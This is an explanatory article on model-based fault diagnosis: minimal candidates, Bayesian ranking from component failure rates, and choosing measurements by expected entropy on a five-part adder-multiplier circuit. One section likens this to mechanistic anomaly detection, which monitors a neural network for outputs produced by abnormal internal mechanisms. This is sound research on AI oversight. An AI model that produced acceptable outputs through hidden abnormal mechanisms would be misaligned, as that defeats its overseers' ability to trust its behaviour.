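# Probabilistic ranking of diagnoses and choosing the next measurement

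## From a wrong output to a list of suspects

Model-based diagnosis is a family of methods from artificial intelligence research for finding the broken parts of a device. These methods compare a description of how the device should behave with readings of how it does behave, and look for sets of parts whose failure would explain the difference. Usually several sets would explain it, some containing a single part and others two or more. A technician who cannot test everything needs to know which explanation is most likely and what to measure next.

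Two consecutive papers in a 1987 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave the problem its standard form. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defined a diagnosis in formal logic and gave a procedure for computing every diagnosis of a faulty system. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), which finds the same explanations and then uses probabilities to choose among them. Both methods use a device's design to diagnose it. Reiter contrasts this with programs that encode an expert's rules of thumb, for instance that a certain symptom means a certain part has failed in 90% of cases. Reasoning from the design needs no record of past symptoms and their causes, so it can be used on a device that nobody has repaired before.

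### A circuit with one wrong output

Both papers work through the same small circuit, which Reiter credits to Davis. It has three multipliers and two adders, and its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Component | Rule when working | Value on these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

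The outputs F and G should both be 12, but the technician reads F = 10 and G = 12. Nobody has measured the internal quantities X, Y and Z yet.

In GDE, a component either follows its rule or is faulty, and a faulty component's output could be anything, so GDE needs no catalogue of the ways a multiplier can go wrong. De Kleer and Williams also assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the device and that a quantity keeps its value once measured, which rules out intermittent faults. They allow a faulty component to behave correctly on the present inputs. For example, an inverter (a part that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output is stuck at 1 gives the correct output as long as its input is 0.

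### Two conflicts

A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. Suppose A1, M1 and M2 all work. Then X and Y are both 6, and F must be 12. The observed value of F is 10, so at least one of the three is faulty, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

The other conflict comes from reasoning backwards through an adder. The sum and one of the terms determine the other term, even though no signal travels that way through the physical part. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, F = 10 means that Y must be 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 also works, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But the measured value of G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. It doesn't include M2 because the value of Y was calculated from the reading at F, without assuming that M2 works.

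The correct value at G does not prove that A2, M2 and M3 are all working, because two faults may cancel. A correct value at G is also hard to explain alongside a wrong value at F unless A1 or M1 is faulty or there are at least two faults.

To find conflicts, GDE stores with each value it derives the smallest sets of components that the derivation relied on. The value Y = 4 relies on A1 and M1. The value Y = 6 relies either on M2 alone or, working back from G, on A2 and M3. Y cannot be both 4 and 6, so combining the set for 4 with each set for 6 gives the two conflicts. Any larger set that contains a conflict is also a conflict, so GDE keeps only the minimal ones, which contain no smaller conflict.

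### Four minimal candidates

A candidate is a set of components that could all be faulty, with every other component working, without contradicting the observations. Square brackets mark candidates, so [A2, M2] is the hypothesis that A2 and M2 are faulty and the other three components work. Every conflict contains at least one faulty component, so a candidate must include at least one member of every conflict. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set.

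Before any output is known, each of the five components could be working or faulty, which makes 2⁵ = 32 candidates. The reading F = 10 eliminates the four that contain none of A1, M1 and M2: the empty set [] (nothing is faulty), [A2], [M3] and [A2, M3]. The reading G = 12 eliminates only one more, [M2], because if M2 were the only faulty component, Y would be 4 and G would read 10.

That leaves 27 candidates, and the list would be hopeless for a larger device: with 20 components it starts at over a million. GDE avoids writing it out. If a set of faults can explain the readings, so can any larger set that contains it, because a component supposed faulty is free to produce any output, including the right one. The program therefore stores only the minimal candidates and updates them as conflicts arrive:

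1. With no conflicts, the only minimal candidate is [].
2. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules out []. Adding one member of the conflict at a time gives [A1], [M1] and [M2].
3. The conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3} leaves [A1] and [M1] standing, since each contains one of its members. It rules out [M2], which GDE extends by each member in turn, to [A1, M2], [A2, M2], [M1, M2] and [M2, M3].
4. [A1, M2] contains [A1], and [M1, M2] contains [M1], so neither is minimal and the program drops both.

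What remains is [A1], [M1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3]. Each one fixes all three internal values:

| Minimal candidate | X | Y | Z | How it accounts for F = 10 and G = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [A1] | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| [M1] | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4 |
| [A2, M2] | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |
| [M2, M3] | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 gives 4, M3 gives 8, and their sum is 12 |

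De Kleer and Williams expect the minimal candidates to be few and small in practice, because one, two or three simultaneous faults can usually explain the symptoms. They estimate that the number of minimal candidates typically grows as about the square or cube of the number of potential faults, but exponentially in the worst case.

Reiter derives the same four sets by pure logic. He proves that the diagnoses of a system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states this result in nearly the same terms. Reiter uses the word "diagnosis" only for the minimal sets, on a principle of parsimony, whereas de Kleer and Williams treat the minimal sets as shorthand for all 27 candidates. This difference doesn't affect the logic, but it matters when assigning probabilities, because the larger candidates are also possible and receive part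 of the total probability.

### Where the logic stops

We can't tell from these derivations whether [A1] is more likely than [M2, M3], because both are consistent with the readings and consistency does not come in degrees. Reiter writes that when a system has several diagnoses, nobody can single out one of them without further information. He also remarks that people normally judge single faults more likely than multiple ones, because they expect components to fail independently. That seems right, but it depends on how often components fail, which the circuit diagram doesn't show. It also doesn't help us choose between [A1] and [M1], since both are single faults.

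Logic is better at working out how a measurement would change the list of candidates. If X is 4, M1 must be faulty, and [M1] is the only minimal candidate left. If X is 6, the other three remain. A measurement can also produce new minimal candidates. Reiter considers the case in which Y is 5. None of the four minimal candidates predicts this value, so four triples replace them: [M1, M2, M3], [A2, M1, M2], [A1, M2, M3] and [A1, A2, M2].

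But the choice of what to measure also depends on how probable each candidate is. Going by the table, a technician who only counted minimal candidates would pick Y, which splits them two against two, while X and Z both split them three against one. De Kleer and Williams pick X because [A1] and [M1] are far more probable than either two-component candidate, and X is the only measurement that tells [A1] and [M1] apart. Reiter says that de Kleer and Williams go beyond his theory by computing the probabilities of the diagnoses and using them to choose measurements.

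### Bayes' rule and entropy

Computing those probabilities takes Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a reading under a given candidate into the chance of that candidate after the reading:

P(candidate | reading) = P(reading | candidate) × P(candidate) / P(reading)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the candidate's posterior probability, and P(candidate) is its probability before the reading. Statisticians call P(reading | candidate) the likelihood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains. A candidate that predicts a different value has a likelihood of 0, so its posterior probability is also 0. Eliminating candidates by logic is therefore a special case of the rule, which also divides the probability among the remaining candidates. The rule needs starting values, which GDE calculates from each component's prior failure probability, the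 chance that the component is faulty before any observations.

Choosing a measurement also requires a number for how uncertain the diagnosis still is. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied the usual one, the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. He showed that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only measure of uncertainty that varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total whether a choice is made in one step or in stages. If there are two suspects, each with probability 0.5, the entropy with logarithms to base 2 is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0 if one suspect is certain. The base only changes the unit. GDE uses natural logarithms, so the first two values become 0.69 and 0.33,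 but their order stays the same. De Kleer and Williams treat entropy as a rough estimate of the work remaining, since finding an item of probability p by repeated halving takes about log(1/p) steps.

### The numbers inside a neural network

A neural network also has internal quantities. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through layers of arithmetic, and training, not a designer, sets the constants in that arithmetic. The intermediate results for a given input are called activations. They correspond roughly to X, Y and Z, except that nobody has written down what any of them should be. People want to rank suspicious activations because a network may give an acceptable output by an abnormal route, much as the circuit gives the right value at G when M2 and M3 are both faulty. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) considers someone who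 receives a trained network without knowing how it was trained, has a trusted set of inputs on which it is known to behave normally, and must decide whether its output on a new input comes from the same internal mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors fitted to activations recorded from several layers on trusted prompts. A program can copy out every activation, but a large network has far more than anyone could study, so an investigator also has to choose which ones to examine.

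### Where the approaches differ

Methods for ranking diagnoses and choosing measurements differ in how exact the probabilities have to be. GDE takes a prior failure probability for every component, from the manufacturer or from observation. De Kleer and Williams mention in a footnote that their formula for scoring measurements becomes much simpler if all components fail with the same small probability, so rough figures may provide most of the benefit.

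There is also disagreement about the goal. GDE aims to identify the faulty components in as few measurements as possible, and treats every measurement as equally expensive. Costs affect only the decision to stop. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate's probability reaches, say, 0.9, or a higher threshold if a misdiagnosis would be serious. A repair shop may prefer to weigh costs from the start, and might replace a cheap adder without ever being sure it was faulty.

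The deepest difference is that Reiter's theory needs a fixed list, drawn up in advance, of the components that might fail, while a neural network may have no such list. Reiter admits that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, in which two wires touch when they should not, because no component on the list is at fault. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an anomaly detector fitted only to ordinary cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues for this approach, known as mechanistic anomaly detection, because it could flag an output that a network produced for abnormal reasons even when nobody can describe the mechanism satisfactorily. The same passage adds that researchers would still have to be confident about what counts as one mechanism within the network, which partly restores Reiter's requirement. Current methods for taking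 networks apart do not yet give them that confidence.

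## Ranking candidates by how often components fail

The readings F = 10 and G = 12 leave 27 candidates for the five-part circuit. Ranking them with Bayes' rule requires the probability of each candidate before any reading, and the probability of each reading under each candidate. The second set of probabilities had long been the obstacle. De Kleer and Williams point to medical diagnosis, where researchers already used Bayes' rule to choose among diseases but had to estimate these conditional probabilities from experience. A program with only 10 hypotheses and 5 yes-or-no tests needs 2,420 of them. (The total matches 10 × (3⁵ − 1), one number for each hypothesis and each combination of positive, negative and omitted tests, except the one that omits every test.) Early medical programs also assumed that the patient had only one disease, and the number of probabilities grows exponentially without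 that assumption.

GDE needs no such table of conditional probabilities, because it calculates from the circuit's design which readings should follow from each candidate. The user supplies only the prior failure probability of each component, which is five numbers for this circuit. A manufacturer who knows how often a type of component fails, such as a multiplier, can reuse that figure for every circuit that contains one.

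### The prior probability of a candidate

De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so that the failure of one makes no other failure more or less likely. The prior probability of a candidate C is then a product with one factor for each component in the device:

P(C) = (product of p(c) over the components c in C) × (product of 1 − p(c) over all the others)

Here p(c) is the prior failure probability of component c. The second product accounts for the remaining components, which must all work if the candidate is correct. If every component has p = 0.01, the candidate [] (nothing is faulty) has probability 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Each single fault has 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.0096, and each pair has 0.01² × 0.99³ = 0.000097. Each additional fault multiplies the prior by 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, so [A1], which logic alone could not rank against [M2, M3], starts out 99 times as probable.

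This formula gives the usual preference for single faults when all the failure rates are low and similar, but unequal rates can make a multiple fault more probable. For example, if A1 fails in one device out of 10,000, and M2 and M3 each fail in one out of 20, then [M2, M3] is about 28 times as probable as [A1].

### Updating on a reading

Suppose a technician measures a quantity that has m possible values and reads the value v. The likelihood of that reading depends on what the candidate predicts:

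| The candidate's prediction | Likelihood of reading v |
|---|---|
| A value other than v | 0 |
| The value v | 1 |
| No value (the candidate is uncommitted) | 1/m |

A candidate is uncommitted when its supposed faults block every route from the known values to the quantity in question. De Kleer and Williams then treat all m values as equally likely. The overall probability of the reading, which is the divisor in Bayes' rule, is:

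P(reading v) = (total probability of the candidates that predict v) + (total probability of the uncommitted candidates)/m

De Kleer and Williams call the 1/m estimate "suspect". Real faults often favor particular values. For example, an output stuck at 1 gives 1 every time. They considered assuming that a faulty component is misbehaving on the present inputs, which would shift probability away from the correct value, but decided against it because a broken component can still give the right output on some inputs.

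They nevertheless expect the error to be small. Minimal candidates tend to fix the values of most quantities in the device, so the uncommitted candidates are mostly larger ones, whose extra faults make them improbable. They even suggest using a likelihood of 1 for uncommitted candidates as well, which in their experience greatly simplifies the computation and rarely changes how many measurements a diagnosis takes. The likelihoods of the m possible readings then no longer add up to 1, so the program has to rescale the surviving candidates' probabilities to add up to 1.

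### The circuit with a failure rate of 1 in 100

De Kleer and Williams work through the circuit with p = 0.01 for every component and m = 16.

The first reading is F = 10. The four candidates that contain none of A1, M1 and M2 predict F = 12, so their probability drops to 0. Their priors summed to 0.99³ = 0.970299. The other 28 candidates are uncommitted because each includes a faulty component that F depends on. They all receive the same factor, which cancels in rescaling whether it is 1/16 or 1. Each one's new probability is therefore its prior divided by the remaining 0.029701, so [A1], [M1] and [M2] rise to 0.009606/0.029701 = 0.323 each.

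The second reading is G = 12, and this time the 28 candidates do not all receive the same factor:

- [M2] predicts G = 10, so its probability drops to 0.
- [A1], [M1] and [A1, M1] predict G = 12, because A2, M2 and M3 work in all three. Their priors add up to 0.019309.
- The other 24 are uncommitted. Their priors add up to 0.000786.

[A1] and [M1] each have a posterior probability of 0.009606/(0.019309 + 0.000786/16) = 0.496 with the 1/m rule, and 0.009606/(0.019309 + 0.000786) = 0.478 with the shortcut. De Kleer and Williams report 0.478, so their example uses the shortcut, although the formulas they derive use 1/m.

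| Candidate | Before any reading | After F = 10 | After G = 12, 1/m rule | After G = 12, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 0.951 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [A1] | 0.0096 | 0.323 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| [M1] | 0.0096 | 0.323 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| [M2] | 0.0096 | 0.323 | 0 | 0 |
| [A1, M1] | 0.000097 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| [A2, M2] | 0.000097 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0048 |
| [M2, M3] | 0.000097 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0048 |

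The choice of rule barely changes the probabilities of the two leading candidates, as de Kleer and Williams expected, because the 24 uncommitted candidates held only 2.6% of the probability before the technician read G. It has a large effect on [A2, M2]. If A2 and M2 are both faulty, G reads 12 only because two errors happen to cancel. The 1/m rule divides the candidate's probability by 16 for that coincidence, while the shortcut leaves it unpenalized. Under the 1/m rule, [A1, M1] is 16 times as probable as [A2, M2], even though [A2, M2] is minimal and [A1, M1] is not. A program that kept only minimal candidates would therefore discard [A1, M1], the third most probable candidate.

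In this example the real fault is [A2, M2]. The next reading, X = 6, eliminates [M1] and raises the probability of [A1] to 0.942 with the shortcut, or 0.996 with the 1/m rule. Both are above 0.9, the level at which de Kleer and Williams suggest a diagnosis could stop. A technician who stopped there would replace a working adder. De Kleer and Williams continue measuring, and the readings Y = 4 and Z = 6 give [A2, M2] a probability of 0.970.

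This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong. If components fail independently at 1 in 100, most devices with the readings F = 10, G = 12 and X = 6 will have a faulty A1. De Kleer and Williams also describe their example as an unusual fault. After X = 6, however, the shortcut gives the true answer a chance of about 1 in 105, while the 1/m rule gives it about 1 in 1,600.

### Generating the likely candidates first

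For a large device, a program has to find the probable candidates without listing all of them. Calculating one candidate's posterior probability requires P(reading), which depends on all the others. But P(reading) is the same divisor for every candidate, so a program can rank candidates without knowing it. De Kleer and Williams propose a best-first search, which generates candidates in decreasing order of probability and stops at some fraction of the best one's probability, for instance a tenth. After F = 10 and G = 12, such a search would return only [A1] and [M1].

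De Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), spell the search out for Sherlock, the program they built as an extension of GDE. It relies on the fact that a reading multiplies a candidate's probability by 1, 1/m or 0 before rescaling. None of these is greater than 1, so the prior is an upper bound on what the candidate can score. In outline:

1. Take the candidate with the highest upper bound among those that are consistent with all the conflicts found so far.
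2. Work out what it predicts. If a prediction contradicts a reading, record the new conflict, drop the candidate and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise multiply its prior by 1/m for each reading it failed to predict.
4. Stop if no unexamined candidate has an upper bound high enough to displace the leading ones. If some candidate does, return to step 1.

The usual settings limit the search to the five most probable candidates, plus any that tie with the fifth. The search ignores candidates less than a hundredth as probable as the best one, and it can stop once the leading candidates account for 75% of the total probability.

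Alternating between candidates and conflicts in this way avoids a circular problem. Sherlock saves work by making predictions only for the leading candidates, but it can't identify them until it has found enough conflicts, and it finds conflicts by making predictions.

Leaving a candidate off the list does not rule it out. In the circuit, [A2, M2] is too improbable to make the list after G = 12. When the later readings X = 6 and Y = 4 eliminate both [M1] and [A1], the search continues to less probable candidates and reaches [A2, M2].

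### Probabilities for particular ways of failing

GDE has one failure probability per component and no information about how the component fails. In De Kleer and Williams's example, GDE treats a faulty light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit after someone disconnects it. Sherlock replaces the single number with a probability for each behavioral mode, which is a distinct way the component can behave, correct or faulty. A digital inverter, for instance, can be good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, or in an "unknown" mode, which covers unanticipated failures and makes no predictions. The probabilities of a component's modes add up to 1, and a candidate's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the modes it assigns to the components.

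A chain of three inverters, A, B and C, shows the effect. The input is 0, so the output should be 1, but it reads 0. If each inverter has a single failure rate, the same for all three, GDE ranks them equally. Suppose instead that each inverter is good with probability 0.99, that A and B usually fail by sticking at 1 (0.008), and that C usually fails by sticking at 0 (also 0.008). For each inverter, the opposite stuck value and the unknown mode have probability 0.001 each. A's usual failure cannot account for the reading, because 1 is its correct output for this input. The usual failures of B and C both can, and each has a posterior probability of about 0.43. A stuck at 0 would also produce the reading, but its posterior probability is only about 0.05.

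A second test on the same chain shows the effect of the 1/m rule. The technician changes the input to 1 and reads 0, which is the correct output. This reading eliminates no candidate, but it halves the weight of each unknown mode relative to the stuck-value explanations, because only the stuck-value explanations predicted it (m = 2 for a digital signal). The two leading explanations rise to 0.450, and each unknown mode falls from about 0.027 to 0.014. De Kleer and Williams describe the 1/m rule as a bias toward candidates that predict a measurement, and they admit that its assumption of equally likely values is "sometimes invalid".

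The extra detail makes the search much larger. If each of n components has k modes, there are kⁿ candidates, compared with 2ⁿ in GDE. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each. A 400-gate circuit has more than 10²⁴⁰ candidates, so the method would be unusable at that size without a best-first search.

### Failures that are not independent

Assuming that components fail independently keeps the number of inputs small. Without this assumption, a user would need to supply a probability for every combination of faults, or 31 numbers instead of five for the five-part circuit. De Kleer and Williams said in 1987 that their approach could be extended to dependent faults if someone had the "voluminous data" needed. Two years later they called the assumption "sometimes unfounded". De Kleer still makes it in *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent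 Faults* (2009), and warns that dependent failures may lead to misdiagnosis.

Suppose M2 and M3 in the circuit share a power supply, and a surge destroys both in one device out of 1,000. The prior of [M2, M3] rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.001, so [A1] is only nine times as probable as [M2, M3], instead of 99 times. A program that assumes that components fail independently would set [M2, M3] aside too readily. One remedy, if somebody thinks of it, is to list the power supply as a component with its own failure rate, so that a single fault explains both failures.

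*A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* (de Kleer, Do and colleagues, 2008) mentions service records from a whole fleet of machines, besides manufacturers' figures, as a usual source of failure rates, and proposes updating the estimates continuously. A fleet's rate describes the average machine, so it can mislead about one that is unusually old or heavily used. However, a ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the rates it is based on.

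### Alternatives to 1/m

*A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach* (2017) still uses the rule, giving a likelihood of 1/2 to any diagnosis that predicts neither answer to a yes-or-no question. It rescales the probabilities over the leading diagnoses only.

De Kleer's 2009 paper writes the likelihood for an uncommitted candidate as ε, which may differ for each quantity and each value. The typical choice is still 1/m, but the paper credits work from 2006 with a range of policies for setting ε.

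A better rule than spreading probability evenly over all possible outcomes is most needed for intermittent faults, which GDE's original assumptions excluded. De Kleer reports that, in experience with cars and printers, these faults are among the most common and the hardest to isolate. A worn printer roller may grip the paper 99 times out of 100, so an even spread describes it badly. He therefore gives each component a second number, g, the probability that it behaves correctly on a given occasion when faulty. If there is a single fault and it can affect the reading, the likelihood of the reading is g if it matches what a healthy device would give, and 1 − g otherwise.

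In one of his examples, a wrong output leaves three logic gates equally likely to be faulty, at 1/3 each, and g is 0.9. The technician reads the output of one gate repeatedly and finds it correct every time. The probability that this gate is faulty falls to 0.310 after one correct reading and to 0.148 after ten. Each correct reading makes a fault in the gate slightly less likely but doesn't rule it out.

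The drawback is that users must now find g as well as the prior failure probability. De Kleer notes that g varies widely between components, and he estimates it during the diagnosis from how often a suspect could have been working correctly and how often it was seen to fail. Because g is usually unknown in advance, Abreu and van Gemund (2010), in *Diagnosing multiple intermittent failures using maximum likelihood estimation*, choose the values that make the observations most probable. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2009), in *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis*, tested the program BARINEL on synthetic and real software. They report that it diagnosed faults better than methods that assume persistent faults, and better than earlier models of intermittent ones. This is evidence that a better likelihood can improve a diagnosis, at least for software, where faulty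 code may run correctly on most inputs.

### What "most likely" should mean

Even with exact probabilities, it isn't obvious which one to maximize. Poole and Provan's *What Is the Most Likely Diagnosis?* (1990), posted online in 2013 as *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, compares several definitions of the best diagnosis and shows that they lead to different diagnoses from the same data. Its example circuit has four gates, a, b, c and d, that should block current but may short and let it through. Current flows if a is shorted, or if b is shorted together with c or d. The gates fail independently, with prior probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d. A technician finds that current is flowing.

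| Meaning of "most likely diagnosis" | Winner | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| The gate most likely to be faulty, whatever the others are doing | b | 0.632 |
| The most likely complete description of all four gates | b and c faulty, a and d working | 0.340 |
| The most likely minimal explanation, whatever the other gates are doing | a | 0.409 |

If the technician assumes there is only one fault, the diagnosis is gate a regardless of the priors, because no other gate can let current through by itself.

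Poole and Provan group GDE with programs that look for the most likely minimal explanation. This grouping doesn't quite fit GDE's formula, which includes a factor of 1 − p for every component outside the candidate. GDE therefore assigns probabilities to complete descriptions and would rank [b, c] first.

Switching carelessly between these definitions can produce nonsensical diagnoses. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Candidates and Symptom Clusterings for Multidisorder Diagnosis* (2013) warns that if a doctor marks as present every disorder with a probability above 0.5, the resulting combination may be highly unlikely. In Poole and Provan's circuit, the resulting combination is impossible because only gate b is above 0.5, and b alone cannot let the current through.

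Poole and Provan conclude that the right definition depends on what the diagnosis is for. An engineer who wants to redesign a part needs to know exactly what went wrong, but someone who has to get a computer running again at once only needs to know which circuit board to replace, and doesn't need to tell apart two faults on the same board.

De Kleer and Williams can answer part of this objection. Complete descriptions exclude one another, so adding up the probabilities of the right ones gives any of the other probabilities, as Poole and Provan themselves point out. A technician who wants the probability that b is faulty can add up the probabilities of all the candidates that contain b, although a best-first search that stops early gives only an approximation. De Kleer and Williams had also built some of the flexibility into Sherlock a year earlier. The user can specify which modes need not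 be told apart, and the program then ranks groups of candidates instead of single ones.

This grouping reflects which distinctions matter but leaves out the gains and losses from repairs. Poole and Provan consider a technician who can repair each gate separately, gaining $1 for each faulty gate repaired and losing $1 for each working one. The decision then depends only on each gate's probability of being faulty, and b is the only gate worth repairing, even though a fault in b alone could not have caused the symptom.

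## Choosing the measurement expected to leave least uncertainty

A ranked list of candidates can also guide the next measurement. Each candidate predicts values for some of the unmeasured quantities, so the candidates' probabilities determine how likely each reading is and how the ranking would change after it. GDE uses one-step lookahead, calculating how much entropy each available measurement is expected to leave and choosing the one expected to leave the least. Searching every possible sequence of readings could find the plan that isolates the fault in the fewest measurements on average, but De Kleer and Williams reject this because the decision tree takes too much computation.

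The 1987 paper gives a formula for this but omits most of the algebra. De Kleer and Williams corrected the paper in October 2006, and that version has a full derivation and a simpler result.

### What each candidate predicts

After the readings F = 10 and G = 12, GDE has derived two possible values for X. The value 6 relies on M1, and the value 4 relies either on A1 and M2 or on A1, A2 and M3. A candidate predicts a value if it leaves all the components in one of that value's sets working. So [A1] predicts X = 6 and [M1] predicts X = 4, while [A1, M1] is uncommitted because each set contains A1 or M1.

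Take any quantity x with m possible values. Let S(v) be the set of candidates that predict the value v, and U the set of uncommitted candidates. Write p(S(v)) and p(U) for the total current probability of each set. In this notation, the probability of reading v under the 1/m rule is:

p(x = v) = p(S(v)) + p(U)/m

After x is measured as v, a candidate C in S(v) has probability p(C)/p(x = v), and a candidate C in U has probability p(C)/(m × p(x = v)).

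### Deriving the rule

The expected entropy after measuring x is the average of the entropies that the possible readings would leave, weighted by the probability of each reading:

He(x) = Σ p(x = v) × H(x = v), summed over all values v

Here H(x = v) is the entropy of the candidates' new probabilities after the reading v. Calculating it directly would be laborious. With X, Y and Z unmeasured and 16 possible values for each, GDE would need 48 complete sets of new probabilities to choose one measurement on a five-part circuit. The algebra makes this unnecessary:

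1. Put the new probabilities into the entropy formula. The p(x = v) in front cancels the p(x = v) in their denominators, except inside the logarithms. Each candidate in S(v) then contributes −p(C) log [p(C)/p(x = v)], and each candidate in U contributes −(p(C)/m) log [p(C)/(m × p(x = v))].
2. Split each logarithm into separate terms in log p(C), log p(x = v) and log m.
3. Collect the terms in log p(C). A candidate that predicts a value appears once, with weight p(C). An uncommitted candidate appears m times, with weight p(C)/m each time, which also makes p(C). The total is −Σ p(C) log p(C), which is the current entropy H.
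4. Collect the terms in log p(x = v). Their weight is p(S(v)) + p(U)/m, which is p(x = v) again.
5. Collect the terms in log m. Each of the m values contributes a weight of p(U)/m, so the total weight is p(U).

The result is:

He(x) = H + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m

The current entropy H is the same whatever the technician measures next, so GDE only has to minimize the other two terms. Both depend only on the candidates' current probabilities. GDE adds 1 to their sum, mainly to avoid negative numbers, and calls the result the cost of the measurement:

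cost(x) = 1 + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m

A "cost" of 1 means that the measurement is expected to reveal nothing, and lower is better. This cost doesn't measure money or time. In 1987 de Kleer and Williams called a cost of 0 ideal. The correction changes the ideal to 1 − log m, which a measurement reaches when all m possible values are equally likely and every candidate predicts one of them. With GDE's natural logarithms, the lowest possible cost is 0.31 for a digital signal (m = 2) and −1.77 for a quantity with 16 possible values.

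The formula that de Kleer and Williams printed in 1987 looks different. It sums over only the n values that at least one candidate predicts:

Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log p(U) − (n × p(U)/m) log (p(U)/m)

The two formulas are algebraically the same. Each of the m − n values that no candidate predicts has probability p(U)/m, so together they add (m − n) × (p(U)/m) × log (p(U)/m) to the sum in the corrected version. Adding p(U) log m to this and simplifying gives the last two terms of the 1987 formula. The 1987 formula is harder to read, but it is convenient for a quantity with a huge number of possible values, such as a voltage, because its last term shrinks to zero as m grows. The expected gain then depends only on the probability of each predicted value and the probability that the correct candidate predicts no value.

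### Mutual information

The sum −Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) is the entropy of the reading, which measures how hard the reading is to predict. The other term, p(U) log m, is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the technician knew which candidate was correct. If that candidate predicts a value, the reading is certain and has entropy 0. If it is uncommitted, all m values are equally likely and the reading has entropy log m.

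Subtracting p(U) log m from the entropy of the reading gives the mutual information between the candidate and the reading, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. GDE therefore chooses the measurement with the highest mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so the technician can find how much the reading will reveal about the candidate by calculating how much the candidate reveals about the reading, which is easier. *A unified information criterion for evaluating probe and test selection* (Liu, de Kleer and colleagues, 2008) explicitly proposes mutual information as the criterion and applies it both to measurements inside circuits and to test plans for production plants.

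Machine learning researchers use the same rearrangement to choose which example a program should have labeled next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that the direct calculation needs a new set of probabilities for every possible answer to every possible query, and that the entropy of a complicated model's parameters is often intractable. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer, by contrast, is easy to compute. They describe the best query as the one for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, with each hypothesis giving a high probability to the answer it predicts.

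A simpler rule, maximum entropy sampling, chooses the reading that is hardest to predict, without subtracting anything. It gives the same ranking of measurements when the subtracted term is equal for all of them, but otherwise it can fail badly. If every candidate diagnosis predicts no value for some quantity, the reading of that quantity has entropy log m, the highest possible value, yet it would not change the ranking of the diagnoses at all. Houlsby and colleagues note that in classification this rule can keep querying points where the answer is mostly noise.

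Something similar may have happened with circuits. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2014) first tried measuring the wire with the highest entropy. This did not work very well, which they attribute to the large number of unlikely diagnoses. When they discarded diagnoses with more faults than the circuit really had, the number of measurements fell in almost all cases. In their model a broken gate outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so diagnoses with many faults tend to make wires unpredictable without making them informative. A p(U) log m term would correct for that. Siddiqi and Huang instead find the component most likely to be faulty and measure its highest-entropy variable.

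### Where the idea came from

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to measure how much an experiment is expected to reveal, given what the experimenter already believes. Lindley intended the measure for experiments done to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. It is now called "expected information gain", and statisticians still use it widely (*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2026).

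*Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Bernardo with adding a decision-theoretic justification for expected information gain in 1979. Suppose a forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The expected information gain of an experiment is then exactly the improvement in score the forecaster can expect from running it. A repair shop's losses rarely follow this logarithmic scale, so the most informative measurement may not be the one that saves the most money.

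De Kleer and Williams credit the minimum-entropy method to Ben-Bassat's *Myopic Policies in Sequential Classification* (1978). "Myopic" here means looking one step ahead. Ben-Bassat compared several one-step rules for choosing the next yes-or-no test, and his main finding was that none was consistently better than the others. Alternating between rules didn't clearly help either. This finding may not carry over to GDE's circuit, because he studied tests whose results are independent once the correct class is known. In the circuit, X and Y must add up to the reading at F in any candidate where A1 works. Still, entropy had no proven advantage over other one-step rules when de Kleer and Williams adopted it. They say they chose it as the best evaluation function they could compute efficiently.

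### Four inverters in a row

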